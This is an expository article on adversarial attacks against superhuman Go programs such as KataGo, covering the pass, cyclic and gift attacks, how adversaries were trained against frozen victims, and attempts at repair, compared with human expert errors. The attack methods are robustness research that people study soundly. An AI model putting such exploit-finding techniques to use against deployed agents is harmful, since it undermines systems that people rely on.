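# Do exploitable blind spots in superhuman agents differ in kind from the errors of human experts?

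## Go programs, human experts and what a difference in kind would mean

Go is a two-player board game that the best computer programs have played better than any person since the late 2010s. The strongest learned by playing against themselves. Yet some of these programs lose repeatedly to crude strategies that an ordinary club player would see through. Human experts also make systematic errors, and their expertise causes some of them. Whether the two sorts of failure differ in kind is an open question, and the answer affects how far people can trust an agent that is excellent on average.

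In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, won a handicap match by two games to one against KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin began with a two-stone advantage and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Most people in the Go world still expected Shin to lose. A second report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), put the head start at about 17 points and said that KataGo had to stop computing whenever Shin was thinking. Playing without a handicap, Lee Sedol lost 1–4 to the program AlphaGo in 2016, and Ke Jie lost 0–3 the year after.

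*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that a member of the team, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the online server KGS. The same player then gave the bot a head start of nine stones and won again. A professional with that head start would practically never lose to anyone, human or machine. The amateur relied on one trick, the cyclic attack, in which the player lets the program build a large loop of stones and then captures it. The best player alive, by contrast, needed a two-stone head start against KataGo. The comparison is loose because the two results come from different versions of the program, some years apart.

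### The game

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a grid, which has 19 lines by 19 on a full board. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the open has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores the points they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. The higher score wins.

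Most of the difficulty lies in telling which groups will survive. In this corner position X is Black, O is White and a dot is an empty point:

```
3  O O O O .
2  X X X X O
1  . X . X O
   A B C D E
```

Black's six stones have two liberties left, A1 and C1, and White would have to fill both to capture them. But a white stone on either point would have no liberty of its own and would capture nothing, because the other point would still be open. Each of these points is an eye, and a group with two eyes is alive, meaning that no attack can remove it. If the black stone on B1 were missing, Black could play there first and have two eyes again. If White played there first, Black could never make more than one eye, and White could eventually capture everything. Players call a group in that position dead, even though its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game.

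A false eye looks like an eye, but the opponent can destroy it by capturing some of the stones around it. When two neighbouring groups both lack two eyes, each player races to capture the other's group. In the simplest case the players only have to count liberties, and a group with five beats a group with four, whoever moves first. Misjudging a large group can lose a player dozens of points, which is usually enough to lose the game.

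### How a self-taught program chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a neural network with two outputs, (p, v) = f(s), where s is the board position. The output p assigns a probability to every move, and v is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Researchers usually refer to a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning, although the two share most of their layers.

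A program could simply play the move with the highest probability. KataGo without any lookahead is already about as good as a weak professional, by the estimate of Wang and colleagues. The rest of its strength comes from tree search, which tries out moves and replies before committing to one. Each trial, or playout, starts from the current position and walks down the tree of moves examined so far. At every step it takes the move c with the highest score on this formula, as Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives it for KataGo:

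V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total playouts of all moves here) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined beyond that move, P(c) is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, and N(c) is the number of playouts the move has received. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has explored little. At the end of the path, the program adds one new position to the tree, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages above it. When the playouts run out, the program generally plays the move that received the most playouts. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

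Search can correct the network's errors, but the network determines which moves the search examines. In Wu's paper, an untried move starts with a provisional value up to 0.2 below that of the position it comes from. By a rough calculation with the paper's constants, if the policy network assigns the right move a probability of one in a thousand, and the favoured move keeps looking sound, the search tries the right move only after about 35,000 playouts on other moves. Unlimited search would eliminate every such error, but no computer can come close to that.

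The training data come from self-play, that is, from games of the program against copies of itself. AlphaZero began with random moves and knew only the rules. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result and π is the distribution of visits that the search produced. The first term pulls the value estimate towards what happened in the game. The second pulls the move probabilities towards the choices of the search, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small. Since network plus search plays better than the network alone, the network always learns from a player somewhat stronger than itself, and its improvement makes the next round of search stronger in turn. KataGo's main run in Wu's paper took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

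Self-play can leave a program with simple weaknesses because it covers only the positions that copies of the program tend to reach, with some random variation added. A type of position that neither copy steers towards will hardly appear in the data, so nothing forces the network to judge it correctly. There was a respectable argument for expecting no such weaknesses. The opponent in training is as strong as the program and takes advantage of every mistake, so exploits that are easy to find should turn up early and disappear. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops far short of that ideal.

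### What "superhuman" measures

In the sense the Go literature supports, a superhuman program is stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which is calculated from match results. A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against other programs. It lost no games to Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and beat an earlier DeepMind program 60 to 40 at Go.

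The comparison between KataGo and human players is indirect. Wang and colleagues started with another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, and used matches between programs to estimate KataGo's rating. They put it at about 2,740 without search and about 4,500 with 512 playouts a move, when the best human was rated 3,845. On the Elo scale, KataGo with 512 playouts would be expected to win about 98 of 100 games against that player. The estimate is less certain than it looks, because a 20–0 record establishes only a win rate above 83% at the usual 95% confidence level, but the conclusion that KataGo outplays professionals hardly depends on the exact figure.

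It does depend on the assumption, which the same team states, that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Their own experiment provides a counterexample. They trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, and it won the large majority of their games. Professionals lose to KataGo, yet a novice on the team beat the adversary comfortably. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. A rating summarises results against the opponents a player has met, so it doesn't show how that player would do against someone who has studied its particular weaknesses.

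Superhuman play is also not perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) defines solving a game as finding a strategy that guarantees the best possible outcome however the opponent plays. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that 5×5, or possibly 5×6, is the largest board for which anyone has proved such a strategy. Every program therefore makes mistakes on the full board, as expected. It is more surprising that some of these mistakes form a blind spot, a class of situations that the program misjudges systematically and with confidence. It is also surprising that a weak player can learn an exploit, a strategy that reliably leads the program into those situations and wins.

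### Systematic errors and slips

The human counterpart to a blind spot is a systematic error, which recurs in one class of situations, goes in the same direction each time and shows up in other experts with similar training, so an observer who knows the pattern can predict it. Most expert mistakes do not qualify. A professional who miscounts liberties in the fifth hour of a game has made a slip. The same player would probably get the position right the next morning, and another professional would get it right at once. The best-known candidate for a systematic error is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps the expert from seeing a better one.

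Programs also make something like slips, because their search and choice of move involve some randomness. One lost game is therefore weak evidence of a blind spot. Researchers can easily check for one by restoring the same network and giving it the same position a thousand times. They can't do this with experts, who remember earlier attempts. Wang and colleagues note this asymmetry when they discuss ratings on public servers, where people can play a bot repeatedly and adjust their strategy while the bot stays the same. Evidence about human errors has to come mainly from many experts on similar problems, which limits how closely the two literatures can match.

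It also matters whether expertise produced an error or merely failed to remove it. A study needs to compare experts with weaker players to tell which happened. If novices do as well as masters on a problem, or better, the masters' training has probably hindered them.

### Five questions

To tell whether a Go program's failure differs in kind from a human expert's error, it is more useful to check whether the same explanation covers both, and whether the same measures expose and remove both, than to rely on how bizarre the failure looks to a Go player, which is poor evidence. The comparison involves five questions: what causes each failure, what exposes it, how severe it is, whether thinking longer corrects it, and whether one demonstration is enough to fix it.

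The errors of Go programs and human experts may have more similar causes than it appears. Players judge a doubtful eye by a rule of thumb that counts how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent holds. In the Go Magic interview, Wu explained that the rule fails for groups that form a loop, where two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. People also misjudge this shape when they first see it. Such groups are rare in training games, and Wu thinks the network applies to them what works for ordinary groups. An expert who applies a well-practised pattern to a case it doesn't fit would fail for much the same reason. The causes would differ if the expert had the right concept but failed to use it, while the network lacked the concept.

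The conditions that expose the failure are harder to compare fairly. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. Their strongest adversary needed about a million training games to learn its strategy. If expert errors surface in a single well-chosen problem, that might indicate a real difference. It might equally be because nobody can play a million games against a human expert who remembers none of them.

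The severity of an error depends on more than the points it loses. A professional who picks the second-best move and still wins has made a minor error, and a program that throws away a won game has made a serious one, but the more informative comparison is with a much weaker player in the same position. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, their Go expert thought that someone with a few months' experience might have found the move that would have saved KataGo. That is one strong player's opinion of one position, and the team did not test beginners on it. The adversary's losses to amateurs do not establish that weaker players would have avoided KataGo's error either. The adversary chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, and it plays poor Go in general, so people could beat it without recognising the trap.

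For a program, thinking longer means more visits. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them. In five positions from games against a stronger version of the attack, a billion visits were not enough. Minutes of human thought can't be converted into visits, but one can compare whether the error fades with more time, and whether experts use the extra time to look elsewhere or to go over their first idea again.

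Human experts may also correct a blind spot more easily than programs do. Wu's impression is that people grasp the looping shape after a few examples, whereas a network needs very many and still fails in unusual cases. This contrast is partly due to the set-up, because a program like KataGo does not learn during play and changes only when someone retrains it. People who understand an explanation may also still repeat the mistake under pressure in a new position, so a fair test would have to measure whether they avoid it there.

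The five answers need not agree. Two failures could have the same cause but respond quite differently to repair, and much of the disagreement is about which question should count most. One view is that the failures differ in kind, because the programs break down in ways that Wang and colleagues call "quite different from human-like mistakes". Another is that they are the same kind of failure, a habit applied beyond the cases that formed it, and look different only because researchers can attack a frozen program a million times and cannot do this to a person. The third view, to which Wu's remarks come closest, is that they differ mainly in how they are repaired, since a person can learn from a handful of examples what a network needs thousands of variations to learn.

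## Opponents trained to beat superhuman programs

The adversary that beat KataGo and lost to a novice learned Go much as KataGo did, except that it practised against frozen versions of KataGo instead of against itself. Over about a million games, it learned whatever beat them. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker who keeps to the rules could beat the program this way without becoming a strong player.

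### Training against a frozen victim

In a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, and the victim does not learn from its defeats. The adversary can also feed any position into the victim's network and read the move probabilities and the value estimate, but it cannot inspect the weights. The team calls this grey-box access. Anyone who runs a copy of a Go program on their own computer has this access, so the assumption is realistic for an open-source program like KataGo.

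A better Go player, or the same player given longer to search, would also beat KataGo, but the team would hesitate to call that an attack. They therefore tracked how much computation the adversary used as well as its win rate, and looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some other player, and that player beats the adversary. Such a cycle suggests that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness.

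The team calls the training method victim-play. It uses data only from the adversary's own turns, because learning from the victim's moves would teach the adversary to imitate its opponent. The tree search also had to change. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way KataGo would, which makes sense in self-play but misleads an adversary facing a different player. The modified search treats the two players differently:

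```
adversary to move:  take the move that scores highest on
                    KataGo's usual formula, nearly unchanged

victim to move:     draw a move at random from the victim's
                    own probabilities, p_victim(move | position)
```

The rule for the victim's turns lets the adversary find exploits. A move that any competent opponent would refute can still score well if the victim's network rarely proposes the refutation.

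This search takes little compute, but it models a victim that does not look ahead. A more accurate version reruns the victim's search at each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the compute by the number of visits the victim uses. The team trained with the less accurate version even when the real victim searched deeply, so the adversary often had an inaccurate model of its opponent.

The adversary's network started from random weights and was small, needing about a fiftieth of the computation that the strongest victim's network needs to evaluate a position. A random network loses every game to a strong opponent, so the results give it little to learn from. KataGo's training method reduces this problem because the network also learns to predict things like who will own each point at the end, which it can learn from lost games as well as won ones. The adversary also trained against a sequence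 of stronger and stronger victims. KataGo's developers had published snapshots from its entire training history, so the adversary could begin with an early, weak one and move on whenever it won more than half its games. In the longer of the two main runs, it worked through 11 snapshots without search. It then faced the strongest of them with more and more search, from 2 visits a move up to 131,072, and had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

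### The pass attack

The first target was KataGo's strongest network playing without search. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary's play looks absurd, because it takes one corner and leaves stones scattered across the much larger area that KataGo controls. Human players would agree at the end of the game that the scattered stones are dead and remove them. Under the computer rules used here, they stay on the board unless they lie inside an area that is already unconditionally safe. An empty area counts only if it touches stones of a single colour, so KataGo has to capture the scattered stones to score the space around them. It passes instead, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with KataGo behind.

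Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% every time and predicted a lead of about 135 points on average, although KataGo was one move away from losing by 86 points.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that players normally apply this scoring rule only after capturing all dead stones, and that the adversary loses under any realistic judgement. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo trained on these rules more often than on any other set, that its network receives the game's rules as an input, and that they had switched off the optional settings that make it pass early to suit human opponents. That answers the charge of unfairness, but the attack still isn't good evidence of an unhuman failure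 because, as the team concedes, a person might well pass in the same position, believing the game already won. The weakness is also shallow, since KataGo no longer lost to this adversary when it used 32 visits a move. Without search, an older KataGo network lost every game even to a script that played random legal moves.

A short patch stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still has a legal move outside its own unconditionally safe territory, which forces it to clear up the scattered stones. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The patched program is nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits. But the patch works only because somebody wrote knowledge of Go into the code, and it created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever plays first loses their stones, so the right choice is to pass, which the patch forbids. A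 separate adversary, which began training with the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up such standoffs. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

### The cyclic attack

The team then repeated the procedure against the patched victim. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the project, one of the researchers recalled doubts about whether the method would beat the stronger victim. They considered cancelling the run and let it continue mainly because some processors were idle. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped.

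The team's Go expert later sampled games from successive stages of training. Early on, the adversary beat the weakest victims with no pattern the expert could identify. By about 220 million training steps, it was getting the victim to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that the victim could have captured at any time. The victim would eventually fill one of its own last liberties to keep two groups connected and lose everything. This tactic beat strong networks that played without search but almost never worked against victims that searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mostly on loops, but it did not begin to win consistently against victims that searched until about 500 million steps.

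The expert analysed in detail one game in which the finished attack was used against a patched victim with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move, and a human in KataGo's position in a high-level match would also have been well ahead. On move 20, the adversary began to build a small square block of stones that any player would consider dead. Elsewhere it mostly played close to the edge and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that KataGo's strength in the centre later let the adversary add stones there without KataGo responding.

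KataGo's stones gradually closed around the dead-looking block and formed a loop. From move 74, the adversary used the block as the inner part of an encirclement, and over more than a hundred moves it also surrounded the loop from outside. KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move at any time until the adversary played move 189. After that, KataGo could no longer save it, although play went on for another 109 moves.

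The attack usually ends in a very large win or loss. In the sample games on the project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, most of the adversary's wins are by more than 100 points, and its losses range from 127.5 to 282.5 points. The table gives the overall results that Wang and colleagues report. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
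|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is already far stronger than any person at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour a move on a good home computer. The figures for the deepest searches are rough. With 50 games, a result of 72% could reflect a true rate from about 58% to 84%. The team also had to split the search into 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken a program at a given number of visits.

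Training this adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is about 14% of KataGo's training compute, but the adversary played less than 2% as many games because its later games against deeply searching victims needed a lot of compute. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits.

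In most of the games it lost, KataGo predicted victory with over 99% confidence until very late, often until one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates were less extreme and changed much more slowly. Because KataGo's estimates showed so little uncertainty, they gave no warning that could have prompted it to spend more time on the position or play safe.

The win rates probably understate how often KataGo misjudged the loop. The expert reviewed ten games that the adversary lost, and in every one the adversary had built a loop or come within one stone of building one. In four, it failed to capture the group when it could have done so immediately or on its next turn, sometimes because its search assumed that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but usually with moves that also made sense as routine play for a side with a big lead. The team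 also examined 50 games against a victim with a million visits. The adversary lost nine, five of them after a mistake in a winning position. When the researchers reran those five positions with the more accurate search, the adversary found the right move each time.

The weakest victim in these tests, an early KataGo snapshot with a small network, escaped more often than stronger ones. The adversary's win rate against it fell as the attack on the later networks improved. The expert doubts that the early network judged the positions any better. It played many defensive moves when far ahead, including unnecessary ones, and some happened to save the large group. Human beginners do the same because they can't tell when a defence is needed. Stronger networks have learned not to waste those moves. If the expert is right, greater skill removed an accidental protection, which is close to what researchers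 look for when they ask whether expertise causes an error. The evidence is indirect, though, because the adversary was training against the later networks by then, so its attack had also become less suited to the early one.

### Other programs and human imitators

An attack that worked against only one network might be a fluke of that network, so the team also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary's search still modelled KataGo instead of the new opponents. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

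The other programs may not judge loops much better than KataGo, despite the low rates. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player who had watched both the adversary and human imitators argued that all the current programs misjudge the same final positions but differ in which of several nearly equal moves they choose along the way. The adversary had memorised sequences that suited KataGo's habits, so another program could disrupt them by accident, without its evaluation registering a threat. The adversary also made mistakes after reaching a winning position, because KataGo rarely took advantage of them.

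Human imitators got much better results. The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine's attack has the same stages. Pelrine builds a small group for the program to surround, surrounds the resulting loop, and makes its capture certain before the program's evaluation changes, while keeping enough of the rest of the board to win. In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits a move, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the loop by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

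Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and, according to the team's *Human games* page, won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits. The bot on the KGS server lost to Pelrine 14 times, lost once more with a nine-stone head start, and won one game. The attack worked in that game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The experienced player in the online discussion noticed that people set up the loop less reliably than the adversary does, but close off every way out once they are winning.

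So the exploit is a general idea that people can understand and adapt, and several separately trained programs share the weakness. But these programs all learned from self-play with similar methods, so we can infer little from them about programs built in other ways.

A novice on the team beat the adversary by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other, and beat the earlier pass adversary by more than 250 points each time. This completes the circle the team was looking for, in which KataGo beats the novice, the novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Researchers had argued that such circles should become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger. That may hold among players who are all trying to play well, but the adversary was trained only to beat KataGo.

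### Is Go a special case?

Go programs might be unusually prone to exploitable blind spots. A game lasts hundreds of moves, and whether one large group survives can decide it. Working out whether it survives may require following connections across much of the board. Evidence from other attacks and other games supports a limited generalisation.

Around the same time, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind attacked a Go-playing replica of AlphaZero with a similar method, which they called approximate best response. Their attack, published in 2022, won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits, according to Wang and colleagues. The replica's strength is unclear. Wang and colleagues estimated it using two older programs and Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo, and their estimates ranged from about the level of the top 300 human players to slightly better than the best.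 It is also unclear whether Timbers and colleagues had found a new weakness. One of Wang's co-workers thought they had, because a finished board in an early version of the paper showed no sign of a captured loop. Another participant in the same discussion read that version as describing an error about passing at the end of the game, which would make the weakness related to the one used in the pass attack.

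Lan and colleagues looked for errors without using an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two meaningless stones, usually inside territory that one side already controlled. A stone counted as meaningless only if it changed the win rate by no more than 10 percentage points, according to KataGo at 800 visits. The researchers then looked for cases in which the program chose a good move in the original position but a losing move in the altered one. Each game had an average of about 600,000 possible altered positions. The team sped up the search by working backwards from the end of each game and discarding most candidates with a quick test.

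KataGo without search failed in this way in 92% of the games. With 50 visits a move, two added stones were enough to make it choose a losing move in 68% of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games. The team often traced the error to the network's heavy reliance on the most recent move. In one example, KataGo did not capture a large group after two irrelevant stones were added, but it found the capture, even without search, when given a different last move.

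Three amateurs checked 100 of these cases. After a short look, they agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognised the program's move as a mistake 100% of the time when the program had played without search, and 70% of the time when it had searched. But the amateurs saw the correct move next to the wrong one, which is much easier than finding it on an open board, so this is weaker evidence of human superiority than it seems.

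Wang and colleagues also object that the altered move history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless stone, which would hardly ever happen in a real game. They add that an attacker who could dictate the victim's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues found many misjudged positions but no exploit, since they acknowledge that they had no way to steer a program into these positions.

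They also ran a cleaner comparison with a weaker player in NoGo, a board game in which captures are illegal. The weaker player, a traditional search program, had lost all 1,000 of its games against the stronger one. But in 10 of 20 games, the researchers found altered positions in which the stronger program's network, playing without search, made a serious mistake that the weaker program could identify. The stronger program's usual design suggests that it used search in the 1,000 games, so part of the difference may come from switching search off.

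The clearest parallel outside board games comes from Pokémon. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for the game's official tournament format, in which both players choose their moves at the same time and some facts about the opposing team stay hidden. They froze their four highest-rated agents, each trained on a different number of teams, and trained an exploiter against each. The exploiters began from a network that imitated human players, an easier start than the adversary in Go had. After three million training steps, all four exploiters won about 100% of their games.

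These victims were not superhuman. The best one beat an intermediate player in all five games and an advanced player in two of five, and it won some games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. Strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. The agents also beat one another in a cycle. In the single-team setting, agent A beat agent B by 83 games to 17, B beat C by the same score, and C beat A by 62 to 38. Such cycles may therefore be ordinary in this game, whereas in Go they were more surprising.

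More recent work supports the same conclusion, but its agents also fall short of the best human play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of several methods for training agents in a two-player game. The researchers froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained an exploiter against it, and every exploiter eventually won more than half its games. Agents trained against other agents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode.

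The same approach also finds weaknesses in cooperation. An adversary trained to make its partner do badly can just stop working, which reveals nothing about the partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) avoids this by requiring adversaries to act sensibly. In Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, one such adversary exposed a flaw in a partner that was no longer learning. The partner relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise. When they met going the other way, each waited for the other to give way and no work got done. Two people in a corridor can get stuck in the same way, but they usually sort it out within seconds.

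Two poker studies fall outside this kind of experiment. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents an agent that infers an opponent's weaknesses from earlier hands in the same session, much as a human player would. It succeeded against simple hand-written strategies in two miniature versions of poker, so it demonstrates fast adaptation but not an attack on an expert. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of the victim's available actions. In one test, the adversary's choices did 2.3 times as much damage as random removals. But the victim is then playing a different game from the one it trained on, so its losses are weak evidence about blind spots in the original.

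None of the agents in these other games is known to play better than the best humans. The results suggest that an attacker with enough training against a frozen agent can usually find a weakness to exploit. Go remains the clearest case in which the exploited agent was also far stronger than human players.

### Trigger, cost and longer thinking

KataGo's blind spot is hard to reach by accident. The adversary has to play badly in a particular way for a hundred moves or more, accept a huge deficit and rely on KataGo to close the loop. An opponent who tries to play well has no reason to do this, which helps explain why years of use by professionals and enthusiasts had not exposed the blind spot. The exploit also needs space, as the adversary played on boards of various sizes but built its loops and won only on those of at least 12×12. But it does not depend on an exact sequence of moves, since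 human imitators reproduced it against several programs.

Most of the effort goes into finding an attack. Finding this one took a lot of computation and a good deal of luck with idle processors, while using it took Pelrine some study of game records. Other methods may find failures with less effort. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) proposes a method that searches directly for situations in which an agent does badly, without training an opponent. Like Lan and colleagues' method, it identifies these situations but does not supply a player who can bring them about.

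More search helped KataGo, but how much depends on the attacker. The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 72% when it used 10 million. Better judgement of loops may not explain the whole drop. KataGo may build fewer loops when it searches more, and the adversary had never trained against more than 131,072 visits.

Deeper search removes the shallow versions of the exploit, but the adversary can also adapt to this with further training. The team compared 25 wins by an earlier version against victims with modest search to 25 wins by the final version against victims with 10 million visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4, so the fully trained adversary set traps whose consequences lay further ahead. *Beyond the Board* reports that adversaries have also beaten later versions of KataGo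 that trained on loops.

These experiments cannot show whether people have comparable blind spots. Even a million games against an unchanging expert would not match what the adversary had, because its search also tried out KataGo's likely replies hundreds of times before each move. By a rough calculation, it simulated tens of billions of positions during training. The strong Pokémon players who lost games to an agent then adjusted, which KataGo could not do during a match, so an exploit that worked on them once might soon have stopped working. Nobody has found a cyclic attack on professionals, but for these reasons that is weak evidence that none exists.

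## Attempts to repair the programs

A short piece of code had stopped the pass attack. A similar rule for loops would be much harder to write, because the safety of a loop depends on every group inside and around it. Researchers therefore tried to remove the weakness through training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs: practice on hand-made loop positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. Several of them had helped discover the cyclic attack.

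The test of each repair was to freeze the repaired network and train a new adversary against it. Beating the old adversary is a much weaker test, because a network can learn to counter one adversary's tactics and still misjudge loops in general. None of the three repairs withstood a new adversary.

### Practice on hand-made positions

In December 2022, David Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share was 0.08% at first and rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of loop. In these games, both copies of the program have to play out a fight that ordinary self-play almost never reaches, and the result corrects the network's judgement.

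The special practice eventually stopped the adversary that had prompted it from winning, though this took several hundred million training steps. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. By December 2023, KataGo had done about three times as much of the special practice. Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against a succession of new KataGo networks, and it won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The team estimates that the December network needs only 64 visits a move to outplay the best humans.

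In February 2024, Wu added positions from the newest attacks to the training data. By May, this adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The team then retrained the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 processor), it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising, but the team stopped because further training required a lot of compute.

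The new adversary made KataGo build a larger, oblong loop. It also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. The December 2023 network therefore already had this weakness, and Wu's additions had removed only one version of the exploit.

The adversarial training did make KataGo harder to attack. The adversary trained against the December network built almost the same shape inside the loop every time, whereas the original adversary had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because fewer kinds of loop still worked. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten earlier programs with the cyclic attack, also found the new adversary's attack much harder to copy. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, he failed more than 20 times at 512 visits before he succeeded.

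Pelrine finally won by disguising the last threat. One move took away one of the loop's liberties and also threatened to cut off some of KataGo's other stones. KataGo gave up those stones and could still have saved the loop and kept a considerable lead, but it played elsewhere. The project page suggests that the trick worked because the move was valuable for an ordinary reason, which hid the threat to the loop. Such a diversion might work on a human opponent too. Pelrine needed only three attempts to beat the same network with the larger loop, even though KataGo was then using 4,096 visits.

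### The gift attack

The team also looked for weaknesses unrelated to loops. They trained an early copy of the original adversary, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, against the December 2023 network. At one stage, this adversary prolonged 59% of its games until they hit the move limit, apparently because the game was then scored as it stood. The team made such games count as worse than any ordinary defeat, and the stalling stopped. The finished adversary, trained with 6% of the victim's compute, won 91% of games at 512 visits.

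Its exploit depends on a superko rule, which most versions of Go use to stop players from capturing and recapturing the same stones forever. These games used positional superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier arrangement of stones on the whole board. The sequence below shows three neighbouring points without the stones around them. V marks a stone of the victim and A marks a stone of the adversary.

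```
before the gift                .  V  .
victim adds a second stone     V  V  .
adversary captures both        .  .  A
victim wants to recapture      .  V  .   forbidden: same as the start
```

KataGo gives up two stones, predicting that it will take one back. The exchange would be pointless even if the rules allowed it, but they don't, so KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary uses the extra move to complete a second eye, which saves a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead and secures all the territory that depended on it.

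In one game on the project page, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It made its first gift at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. A gift at move 344 revived a whole group, and another at move 366 revived one on the left side of the board. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko currently forbids. That input can't show the problem before the gift, because the recapture becomes illegal only after the adversary has taken the two stones. Wu looked at the network's raw output for these positions and found that neither the suggested moves nor the estimated chance of winning changed when the superko rule did.

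Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule almost never affects which move is best. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, but there the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm. A network that ignores the rule and treats the shape as safe will therefore be right nearly every time. The network has been observed to ignore the rule in these positions, but the explanation of how it came to do so is still a guess.

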